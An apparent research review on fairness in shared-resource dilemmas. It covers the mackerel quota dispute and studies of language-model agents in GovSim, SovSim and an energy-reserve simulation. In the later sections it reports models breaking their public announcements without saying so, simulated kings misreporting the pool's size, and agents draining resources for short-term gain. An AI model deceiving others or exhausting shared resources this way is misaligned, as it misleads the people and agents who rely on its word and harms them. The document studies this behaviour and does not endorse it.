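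### Claims on North-East Atlantic mackerel

Mackerel in the North-East Atlantic swim through the waters of several countries. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland negotiate over the stock as coastal states, and Russian vessels fish it too. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, gives advice each year on the total catch.

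The parties have repeatedly set their own quotas without agreeing on shares. According to ICES (2025), this led to catches that have exceeded the scientific advice by an average of 39 percent since 2010. ICES expected a total catch of 1,090,879 tonnes in its 2020 assessment and 1,199,103 tonnes in its 2021 assessment. In *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2021), ICES advised a limit for the following year that was a third lower than the 2021 estimate. It lowered the limit further in its 2022 and 2023 advice.

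| Year | Advised limit (tonnes) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 794,920 | – |
| 2023 | 782,066 | −2% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | −5% |
| 2025 | about 575,000 | −22% |
| 2026 | 174,357 | −70% |
| 2027 | just under 352,000 | +102% |

The 2025 figure is calculated from the percentage cuts that governments announced for 2026. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reported that the advice for 2026 called for catches 77 percent below those of the previous year. This implies a catch of roughly 760,000 tonnes in 2025, about a third more than the advised limit.

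ICES aims for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch a stock can support over the long term. But ICES (2024) explains that it calculated the appropriate fishing pressure assuming countries would follow its advice. If they keep catching more than advised, the stock is more likely to fall below a safe size and everyone is more likely to catch less in the long run. Overfishing may not explain all of the decline in the advised catch, because fewer young fish or a revised estimate of the stock can also lower it.

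On 15 December 2025, four of the six parties agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and divided 79.45 percent of it among themselves (UK Government, *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations*, 2025). Quota transfers and other adjustments then changed each party's share. The last column shows each final share multiplied by the limit.

| Party | Initial share | Final share | Quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
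| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Total | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,564 |

These four quotas alone exceed ICES's advised 174,357 tonnes by 36 percent, even if the EU, Greenland and Russia had caught nothing.

The deal left 20.55 percent for everyone else. According to World Fishing, the Scottish minister Mairi Gougeon said it would limit the coastal states to about 107.5 percent of the total, compared with almost 118 percent without it. The 107.5 percent figure implies that the EU and Greenland would claim about 28 percent.

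Two disagreements thus added to the pressure on the stock, and in 2026 the dispute over shares was the smaller one. Claims totaling 107.5 percent exceed any limit by 7.5 percent, while the limit itself was 71 percent higher than the headline advice. The group egocentrism index would not measure the disagreement over the limit, because it adds up only shares.

Both sides appealed to science to defend their totals. The Faroese government said that 299,010 tonnes followed ICES's principle for maximum sustainable yield, according to WeAreAquaculture. The EU instead followed ICES's headline advice when it set a provisional quota for the first half of 2026, according to the European Commission (2025), which regretted that there was no agreed total.

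They also used different principles to justify quota shares. In their record, the four parties cite scientific evidence on the mackerel's abundance and distribution as a basis for the shares, which favours countries with many of the fish in their waters. The EU cites past use. Europêche, which represents the EU fishing industry, accused the non-EU countries of disregarding "genuine, sustainable track records" and rewarding inflated quotas. It also objected that the deal excluded Greenland and did nothing about Russian overfishing, World Fishing reported. The EU's fisheries commissioner, Costas Kadis, called the EU's interests in the stock "non-negotiable" and said the deal infringed its rights as a coastal state, according to Agence Europe's *Thirteen EU Member States hope for fair international agreement on mackerel fisheries*.

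As in the imaginary fishery, rivals can reply that heavy past fishing caused the decline. The EU industry tries to answer this objection by counting only sustainable catches.

Later in 2026 the parties cooperated more, though not on shares. In June, the EU, the UK and Iceland decided to extend the regional fisheries commission's new restrictions to their own waters, including a port ban on Russian vessels carrying mackerel above an agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

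On 30 September, ICES more than doubled its mackerel catch advice for the next year because the spawning stock had risen above the precautionary limit (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). British fishermen and processors welcomed the news and called for a wider international agreement (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

The same advice could also be read as bad news. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) described it as an 11 percent cut in catches from a stock that remained overfished. If that cut is relative to the 2026 catch, countries were on course to take about 395,000 tonnes that year, a third more than the four parties' limit and more than double what scientists had advised for 2026.

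The four-party arrangement runs through 2028. Its members also asked ICES to test a rule that would set the total automatically. If the spawning stock fell below a trigger level, fishing pressure would fall in proportion, so a stock at three-quarters of the trigger would face three-quarters of the usual pressure. Such a rule could settle the dispute over the total in advance, but not the one over shares. In the same request, the parties asked ICES to simulate catches consistently 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice, although the average excess since 2010 has been more than 30 percent.

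### Whether the states believe their claims

The mackerel dispute confirms that users with fish at stake make claims that cannot all be met, and that acting on these claims harms the stock. It does not show that any government sincerely considers its claim fair. A government may claim a large share at first to leave room for concessions, or to satisfy its own fishing industry. It may also take more because it expects the others to overfish, as in reactive egoism.

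The British figures illustrate the difference between a claim and a judgment. The four-party record lists three shares for the UK: 25.36 percent initially, 30.55 percent after transfers, and 27.83 percent under its separate agreement with the EU. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* (2025) includes a parallel record between the UK and Norway about access to waters for mackerel fishing. Because access and quotas were both under negotiation, the final share is at least partly the result of a bargain, and it would be a mistake to treat it as Britain's opinion of what is fair.

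Johansson-Stenman and Konow (2010), in *Fair Air*, define fairness bias as the tendency of people with a stake in an environmental question to interpret and apply principles in their own favour, "consciously or not". They conclude that stakeholders typically show this bias, while the views of impartial spectators converge significantly more. Because the definition covers both deliberate and unconscious bias, finding it in a dispute would not show whether the parties are sincere.

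Accountability, efficiency, need and equality are four principles for sharing mackerel, and each leaves room for argument. Accountability means rewarding people in proportion to the contributions they control. A fleet's investment would count, but the route that mackerel take through a country's waters arguably would not, which weakens the case for basing shares on where the fish are found. A country also controls its past catches, but those include any overfishing. Need could favour small coastal communities in almost any of these countries. Strict equality would give each of the six parties about 17 percent, less than Norway or the UK received and more than Iceland or the Faroe Islands did.

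Researchers could therefore help to measure the bias by giving fisheries specialists from uninvolved countries the same evidence as the negotiators and asking them to divide the catch. If each party claimed more than the specialists gave it, that would be evidence of fairness bias. Researchers could also ask the negotiators to estimate the specialists' figures confidentially, with a reward for accuracy, to help show whether the negotiators believed their own arguments.

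Governments' public positions on other fish stocks offer an easier test. A country that bases its mackerel claim on where the fish swim should accept the same principle for a stock that spends most of its time outside that country's waters. If it did so even when this hurt its own fleet, the principle would look like a real conviction. If it switched to arguing from past use whenever that served it better, this would point to fairness bias, but the negotiators might still have talked themselves into believing both arguments.

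## Language-model agents with identical roles: when the shared resource collapses, 2024 to 2026

Commons simulations with language models are easy to rerun with one condition changed, which is impossible with the mackerel negotiations. Each user of the resource is an agent, a language model that repeatedly receives a description of its situation and replies with an action. In many studies, all the agents had identical roles, and they often exhausted the resource. Researchers have offered several explanations, none of which involves biased fairness judgments.

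### How GovSim works

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies have adapted. Five agents, normally copies of one model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three phases:

- Harvest. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch. All the catches take effect at once, and everyone then learns what each agent took.
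- Discussion. The agents talk freely in ordinary language and can propose limits or criticise one another.
- Reflection. Each agent reviews the month and stores its conclusions in memory.

The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. GovSim also has pasture and river-pollution scenarios that use the same arithmetic.

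The agents can sustainably take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, but a small excess is enough to empty it. If each agent takes 11 tons every month, the lake holds 90 tons at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, when the agents take all that is left.

The main measures are survival time (the number of months the resource lasts) and survival rate (the share of runs in which it lasts to the final month). A run counts as a success if the lake holds more than 5 tons before the last harvest, so agents can empty it in month 12 and still succeed. Piatti and colleagues also measured efficiency (the total catch relative to the largest sustainable one) and how equally the agents shared the catch.

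### The first results and a reproduction

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024, at 53 percent. Claude 3 Opus followed with 47 percent and GPT-4-turbo with 40 percent. Most of the smaller models never lasted 12 months, and some emptied every resource in the first month. Agents did better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios, perhaps because they had only one quantity to track.

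The researchers then removed the discussion phase for the four models with survival rates above 10 percent. Agents running on these models without discussion overused the resource by 22 percent more than agents that could talk. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

Piatti and colleagues also tested universalization, which means asking what would happen to the resource if everyone acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups with this warning survived about four months longer on average.

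That sentence prompts an agent to imagine everyone doing the same, but it also gives a number. In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio et al. (2026) attribute the improvement mainly to the number. Across a wider set of prompts, they found that explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical advice.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, which reran the fishery three times for each model and setting. Without the sentence, five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. With it, they took exactly 10 tons each for all 12 months. An agent could do this by treating the stated number as a quota, without any moral reasoning. The sentence also prevented collapse with GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models, but not with the two older Llama 2 models.

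Agents running GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months without help. The GPT-4o agents did so partly by fishing too little, catching only 59 percent of what the lake could have supplied.

The reproduction also raises a problem with GovSim's over-usage measure, the percentage of individual catches above a threshold. Piatti and colleagues' published formula sets the threshold at the sustainable total for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini agents that took 20 tons each never overused the resource. Yet Curvo and colleagues report 100 percent over-usage for them, which makes sense only if the threshold was each agent's 10-ton share. Over-usage figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable, so survival is a safer measure.

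Curvo and colleagues also mixed models to see whether agents that fished sustainably could restrain those that overfished. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the fish stock lasted all 12 months. When the other four agents were GPT-4-turbo instead, the stock lasted 3.7 months on average.

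The limit the agents agreed on may explain part of the difference. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80 tons, which can sustain 8 tons per agent. If the group then agrees on 10 tons each, it will empty the lake in the fourth month, even if everyone keeps the agreement. DeepSeek-V3 agents avoided this by cutting their catches below the usual amount when the stock was low.

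### Newer models do not always do better

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which gives some agents more power than others, used a game with identical roles as a baseline. It reports survival rates of 100 percent for GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in that game. In the 2025 reproduction, however, GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake at once, so details of the simulation can determine whether the same model succeeds or fails.

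Newer models also fail in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which adds a survival requirement to the GovSim fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, from its catch or its savings, and drops out permanently if it falls short. Five agents need 35 tons a round, well below the sustainable total of 50. The table gives the results of five runs per model in which agents could talk but not make binding rules.

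| Model | Runs completed without starvation | Average rounds completed | Rounds with a total catch above 50 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 10.0 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 11.8 | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 12.0 | 5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 8.4 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 12.0 | 0% |

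The two lowest-ranked models failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round. Mistral Large 3 never overfished as a group, but on average fewer than two of its five agents reached the end, because the others caught too little while fish were plentiful. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, with every agent taking only the 7 tons it needed.

Overfishing in these runs usually happened because several moderate catches added up to too much, and hardly ever because one agent took an extremely large catch. Rehm reports that a single agent's catch exceeded the sustainable total for the whole group in at most 1.08 percent of cases.

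These tests used mostly small or older models, and GPT-5 was among the most capable tested. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the strongest models available in late 2026 would share a resource.

### A shared energy reserve

GovSim agents can talk, see one another's catches and remember earlier months. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied at what level of scarcity agents without any of these abilities begin to deplete a resource. They used four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3, each managing the electricity of one household-like user.

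Each of the four agents has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to a shared reserve. At night it can switch off some of its demand, use its battery, and request the rest from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, every agent receives the same fraction of what it requested and must buy the remainder from the utility grid. An agent that keeps its whole surplus therefore needs another 2.75 kWh, and if all four do so, they need 11 kWh in total.

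The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. Before wear, and without contributions, it renews each day by

renewal = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/60),

where *S* is the energy in it and *r* sets the speed of renewal. Renewal is greatest when the reserve is half full, at 15*r* kWh, and falls to zero when the reserve is empty. Heavy use and deep discharge also reduce its capacity.

Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to keep its own electricity service going and a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce future capacity for the whole group. It contained no request to conserve or cooperate. The agents did not know that each run would last 24 rounds.

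In the main experiment, the researchers changed only *r*. They measured the reserve gap, the average percentage by which the reserve fell short of the level at which it renews fastest. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Peak renewal per round | The group's need, relative to peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
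| 11.00 kWh | 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

With all three models, the agents preserved the reserve as long as their combined need did not exceed peak renewal, and depleted it beyond that point. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve. Preserving the reserve when need was lower shows that the agents did not drain it without a reason, but it is not evidence of restraint, because agents that requested only the energy they needed would also have preserved it.

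In that condition, the GPT agents' requests averaged only 4 percent above peak renewal over the first 12 rounds, but the reserve still ran out in all ten of their runs. Once the reserve drops below half of capacity, it renews more slowly, so the same requests exceed renewal by more each round. With 15 kWh left, it renews by only about 6.9 kWh. Gemini agents' early requests were 48 percent above peak renewal.

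All three models still depleted the reserve when the researchers sped up renewal and raised demand to keep the same 120 percent ratio, so slow renewal alone did not cause the depletion.

### Two benchmarks and a diagnosis of short-sightedness

To test whether the groups could have avoided depletion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what would happen under two kinds of ideal decision-making. In both, a kWh bought from the grid costs twice as much as a kWh of demand switched off. In the planner benchmark, a single policy for all four users gives the group the best service over time. In the open-access benchmark, each user maximizes only its own service, given what the others do. A discount factor γ sets how much future service counts. At γ = 0.95, service ten rounds from now counts for 60 percent as much as service now, and at γ = 0.90 for 35 percent.

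At a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the planner kept the reserve at or above its most productive level in every condition, so depletion was avoidable. The self-interested users in the open-access benchmark also kept it there, because each of them would need the reserve later. At γ = 0.90, these users depleted it, with gaps of 36 and 58 percent in the two scarce conditions. Grok's gaps were almost identical to these, and the other models' gaps matched the benchmark's at discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92.

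Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, protecting their current service even though this reduced their later service. They do not claim that the models contain a discount factor, and they acknowledge that limited planning, a partial understanding of how the resource renews, or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same pattern.

Impatience could be reasonable here, because the agents did not know how long the run would last. An agent that thought each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last would have reason to use a discount factor of 0.90. The benchmarks are calculated as if the reserve will be needed forever.

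By a rough calculation, the group in the scarcest condition needs about 1.8 kWh more per round than the reserve can renew. The four agents could close this gap if each switched off less than 5 percent of its nightly demand. Over 24 rounds, they would give up 44 kWh in total, which counts in the benchmarks as the equivalent of buying 22 kWh from the grid. Gemini groups bought 39.7 kWh and Grok groups 28.4, so both did worse than if they had conserved, even within the run. GPT groups bought only 16.8 kWh. Depending on how much demand they also switched off, draining the reserve may have been the better choice for them over 24 rounds, and short-sighted only if the run had continued.

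More reasoning before each decision reduced Gemini's gap from 46 to 10 percent but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

### Competing explanations of collapse

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most models failed in GovSim because they could not mentally simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions. They gave each model 150 problems on each of four skills, such as predicting the stock or calculating the sustainable catch. Models that did better on these problems also survived longer. How often a model chose a sustainable catch when deciding alone was the strongest predictor, accounting for 92 percent of the variation in survival time. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30 percent of the time. People have similarly mismanaged a simulated fish stock when they had no rivals.

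More capable models may do better at everything, so the correlation does not show that foresight was the missing skill. In a variant of the simulation by Curvo and colleagues, agents shared a house and had to give something up to remove accumulating rubbish. The researchers designed this task to be mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet nearly all the models that had failed in the fishery succeeded here, including GPT-4o-mini. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The models may have followed a familiar norm about household chores instead of working out the consequences. If so, whether a group fails depends on how the task is described as well as on a model's ability to predict consequences.

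Models can also work out the consequences of acting selfishly and still do it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model repeatedly decided how much of a 20-token endowment to contribute to a common project. Contributions grew by 60 percent before the group's members shared them equally, so when all seven belonged to the same group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2 tokens on average, compared with 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length before answering.

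That was a giving task, in which keeping everything is the most profitable choice in any single round, whereas preserving a fishery can benefit even a selfish user who will need it later. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, so more reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. When fish were too scarce to feed everyone in Rehm's fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of runs completed without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, although every successful run involved expelling members.

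Groups may also fail because their members cannot coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of a Qwen3.5 model that could not communicate. The resource lasted an average of 26.5 percent of the 12 rounds. The researchers then asked each agent to work out from the shared situation whether the group had to divide the resource, and to take its own share. Survival rose to 85.2 percent of the rounds, still without communication. Because the agents were copies of one model, they tended to arrive at the same division.

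Yuan and colleagues also tested agents that predicted the others' actions before choosing their own. They argue that expecting others to harvest gives an agent a reason to harvest first, which resembles the reactive egoism of people who considered their rivals' perspectives. The evidence for this is mixed, since one prediction method shortened survival to 16.4 percent of the rounds but the simplest one lengthened it slightly, to 32.2 percent.

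Rehm let agents write binding laws as computer code and vote on them. With these laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 groups completed four of five runs without starvation, up from none. Across all eight models, the share of runs completed without starvation rose from 52.5 to 75 percent when fish were plentiful, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without them.

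In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do what they have announced. They told nine models what every player, themselves included, had publicly announced, then let each model choose a private action. Across six one-shot games, the models broke their announcements 56.6 percent of the time, usually without mentioning it. In the fishing game, *n* players could catch up to 5 fish each, but everyone got nothing if the total exceeded 3*n*. If five players have each announced 3 fish, a player who takes a fourth leaves everyone with none. Some models did take too many, but they also frequently took less than announced when this kept the lake from collapsing.

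These broken promises are only indirect evidence about GovSim, because the researchers wrote the announcements and the players would never meet again. In GovSim, each agent makes its own promises in a discussion, and the others see its catch the next month.

A selfish disposition is enough to cause collapse. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be antisocial with a reference model in the GovSim fishery. Groups of the reference model lasted 12 months in all five runs. Groups of antisocial models collapsed after about one month, and a single antisocial agent among four copies of the reference model ended every run early. Because this disposition was trained into the models, the result does not show that groups of ordinary models collapse for the same reason.

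### Why collapse is not evidence of biased fairness

None of these explanations requires an agent to judge its own share more generously than another agent's. The simulations also could not have revealed a bias that depends on unequal claims. When five agents have the same role, need and history, equal, proportional and equal-loss division all give the same result, so no agent can favour the rule that suits its position.

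People can judge fairness in their own favour even when their roles are identical, as the overlapping claims in the 1996 fishery experiment showed. Language models might do the same. These researchers recorded what the agents took and what they said to one another, but did not systematically ask each agent what share would be fair for itself and for the others.

The harvest is not enough to answer that question. If five agents each took 20 tons from a full lake and emptied it, as the GPT-4o-mini agents did, all of the following invented answers would fit that catch.

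| Reason for taking 20 tons | Fair share for oneself | Fair share for each other agent | Fair total | Group egocentrism index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates what the lake can sustain | 20 tons | 20 tons | 100 tons | 1.0 |
| Judges its own share too generously | 20 tons | 7.5 tons | 50 tons | 2.0 |
| Expects the others to take too much | 10 tons | 10 tons | 50 tons | 1.0 |

The first row is at least plausible for some models. Agents that each take 20 tons are dividing all the fish in the lake equally, but an equal share of the sustainable harvest is only 10 tons. When Yuan and colleagues removed part of their prompt, agents divided the resource's full capacity among themselves instead of the sustainable harvest.

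Equal catches do not rule out a self-favouring bias. Copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so if they were biased, they would probably all exaggerate their claims by a similar amount, and the group would score high on GovSim's measure of equality. Only asking the agents about fair shares could distinguish a biased group from an unbiased one.

Scarcity can make collapse likely even when every claim is modest. In Rehm's harshest version of the fishery, the sustainable total falls to 28 tons while five agents need 35 to survive, so agents that take only the 7 tons they each need will gradually exhaust the lake. Under these conditions, no group without laws completed a run without starvation, and the same would be true if the agents were perfectly impartial.

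Identical roles also make universalization unusually easy to apply. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a learning program, not a language model, that evaluates each action as if every agent were taking it. In a simplified version of the GovSim fishery, it learned to take 10 tons per agent and kept the lake full for 12 months. The method relies on interchangeable agents. If one agent needs 20 tons and another needs 5, "what if everyone did this?" could mean taking equal amounts, amounts proportional to need, or amounts that leave everyone short by the same tonnage, and an agent's own position could influence which one it chose.

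## Language-model agents with unequal power or access, 2025 and 2026

Agents with unequal roles may disagree about what is fair, so simulating them could in principle reveal self-favouring fairness judgments. But inequality can also damage a resource more simply, when a powerful agent empties it alone or weaker agents take what they can before that happens. Both happened in SovSim, the simulation behind *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*.

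### Four agents and a pool of $120

SovSim extends the human boss and king games from one round to as many as twelve, with rules much like GovSim's. Four copies of one model share a pool that starts at $120. In each round, an agent normally takes a multiple of $3, up to $30. The money left then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost. The group can therefore take $60 a round from a full pool, or $15 each, without shrinking it. The agents cannot talk, but each receives a history of earlier rounds.

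Three of its four versions follow the human experiment. In the symmetric game, all four agents choose at once. In the boss and king games, three agents choose first, as workers under a boss or peasants under a king. The boss or king moves last, after seeing what the others took, and only a king may exceed the $30 limit. In the new version, the misreporting-king game, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the peasants know the king may lie about it.

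In every version, an agent that takes *z* dollars in a round earns *z*/3 + *R*/4, where *R* is what remains after everyone has taken. As in the human games, taking another $3 leaves the taker 25 cents better off, but the group as a whole loses $2.

Taking more therefore always earns the king more in a single round, but usually not over many rounds. Suppose the peasants take $15 each in every round and leave $75. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 leaves $60, which grows back to $120, and earns $20 a round, or $240 over twelve rounds. Even a king who cares only about money does better not to empty the pool in the first round, unless he expects the peasants to ruin it anyway.

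### Survival by model

The table gives the survival rate over five runs for each of the eleven models.

| Model | Symmetric | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
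| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the six OpenAI and Llama models in the main experiment, survival fell by an average of 53 percent with a boss, 77 percent with a king and 87 percent with a misreporting king. Across all eleven models, it fell by 35, 73 and 87 percent.

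Individual scores are less certain than they look, because five survivals in five independent runs are compatible with a true survival rate of only about 50 percent. The runs may not have been fully independent, because the researchers turned off random variation in the models' answers and several models produced the same result every time. When they allowed more variation, GPT-4o's survival rate in the king game fell to 80 percent at the two highest settings. The average effect is much more certain. In the 120 runs of the main experiment, the pool lasted 3.2 fewer rounds with a boss than in the symmetric game, 6.9 fewer with a king and 7.6 fewer with a misreporting king.

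Two of SovSim's other measures, efficiency and total earnings, contradict each other. If a group takes *E* dollars from a pool of *P*, its members together earn *P* − 2*E*/3 in that round, so they earn most by taking nothing, which would bring in $1,440 over twelve rounds. To get the top efficiency score, a group has to take $60 every round, and it would then earn only $960. In the symmetric game, Llama 3.3 groups scored a perfect 1.00 on efficiency and earned $920, while GPT-4o groups scored 0.81 and earned $1,052. The efficiency measure is adapted from GovSim, where uncaught fish earn the group nothing, but in SovSim the money left in the pool pays everyone. Survival rates avoid this problem, although they don't measure how much a group earned either.

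### Kings who took everything and peasants who took first

The researchers measured the leader's extraction rate, the fraction that a boss or king took of what the others had left in the pool. Across the eleven models, this rate had a correlation of −0.86 with how long the pool lasted, so it accounted for about 75 percent of the variation. They conclude that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource.

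This correlation is partly arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 percent of what was left in the first round, which immediately ended the game. It also doesn't show that the weaker agents did much of the damage in some cases, of which GPT-5 is the clearest.

GPT-5's bosses took about $30 a round and its workers about $9 each, for a total of $57, and the pool refilled every time. The workers in effect left more for the boss, who earned $25.75 a round to their $18.75. GPT-5's kings took less than the bosses in the first round, $25.80 on average, but the peasants took about $15.60 each. The total came to $72.60, the pool began to shrink, and the runs lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Over whole runs, the leader's extraction rate was almost the same in the two games, at 37.3 percent for bosses and 37.5 percent for kings.

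The peasants' figure follows from the $14.40 that the paper lists as what "peasants leave". The paper describes this as the whole pool available to the king, but a pool of that size is too small for anyone to take $25.80 from it. The $14.40 fits the other results only if it is the part of the $30 limit that each peasant left untouched.

The agents had to explain each decision, and GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini peasants often said they took a large harvest because of what they expected the king to do. One o3 peasant reasoned that the king would almost certainly take whatever the peasants left, so only its own harvest counted and it should take the full $30. The belief that others will take too much is the third cause of overuse set out at the beginning, and the peasants held it before the king had done anything.

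Other models failed differently. In one GPT-4o-mini run, the peasants left $78 and the king took $72, after comparing only what it could earn in that round. The king described the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount to grow back, although it was below the collapse threshold. Llama's agents tried to cooperate but did not adjust to a smaller pool. In the first round, the peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, which left $15. The pool grew back to $30, enough to sustain a total take of $15, but the peasants then took $9 each.

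The researchers argue that poor reasoning was not the problem, because the models did well on separate questions about the game. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions testing that skill. But an agent that can answer a question about sustainability may still not consider it when deciding what to take, as GPT-4o-mini's kings showed.

GPT-4o's kings preserved the pool in all five runs, apparently because doing so benefited them. In round 11, one king wrote that it was harvesting modestly so that the pool would refill for the last round. In round 12, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability", and kings in these runs took about $75.

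That last round is also the fairest comparison with people, who played the king game for only one round. Human kings harvested $48, which was $18.16 more than anyone else was allowed to take. The researchers instead compare first rounds, and report that GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 and human kings $18.16, but the human figure counts only that excess. GPT-4o's kings were therefore much more restrained than people while later rounds remained, and greedier than people in the last round.

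Kings who were told that their announcement of the pool's size need not be true lied in 108 of 115 rounds, and most announced a smaller pool than there was. Compared with the ordinary king game, this had no clear effect on how long the pool lasted, but it gave kings a larger share. A false report of scarcity can help preserve the pool if it makes the other players take less and the king does not take the difference. One o3 king announced $80 instead of $120 and then took nothing.

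### Power or a biased judgment

The researchers never asked the agents what share they considered fair, so it is unclear whether a king that takes most of the pool does so because it thinks kings deserve more or simply because it can.

The published explanations give some indirect evidence. Two people read 360 of them, about ten for each combination of model, role and game, and classed each as prosocial or individualistic. They classed 80 percent of GPT-5's explanations as prosocial when it played the boss, 25 percent when it played the king, and none when it played a king that could misreport. The individualistic explanations were mostly about maximizing the agent's own earnings, which is a statement of self-interest rather than a claim about fairness.

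When the agents mentioned fairness, they tended to mean equal amounts. A GPT-4o agent in the symmetric game called $15 fair and took $15. An o3 boss could have taken $30 but matched its workers at $9 to "signal fairness". A GPT-4o-mini agent worked out that everyone could take $15, then took $18 because others might take less, but it did not argue that it deserved the extra $3. None of the kings in the published examples argued that their position entitled them to a larger share.

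This evidence points towards power, short-sightedness and distrust, but it is limited. The researchers chose the examples, the readers were not looking for claims about fairness, and a model's explanation may not reflect why it made its choice. The king's prompt also gave it "the sovereign right" to take any amount, which may have settled the question of entitlement in advance. When the researchers renamed the king "Agent D" and each peasant "Agent A" to test whether the role names mattered, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly as before. However, the paper mentions changing only the names, so the prompt may still have included the "sovereign right".

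SovSim would be well suited to a direct test because the king and the peasants are copies of the same model. Any difference in their answers to the same question about fair shares would have to come from their roles.

### Farmers along a river

In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, over 100 years. Each year, every household decides how many fields to irrigate. The water reaches the households in order, which gives upstream farmers the advantage of first access. What is left flows into a lake, where the downstream households get the first chance to fish.

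In one version, language models made the farmers' decisions. In another, the researchers wrote a payoff formula for each pair of neighbours and used a game solver to find the self-interested choices. In the solver version, farmers irrigated so much that all but the three households furthest upstream were in debt within about ten years. The language-model version followed a similar pattern.

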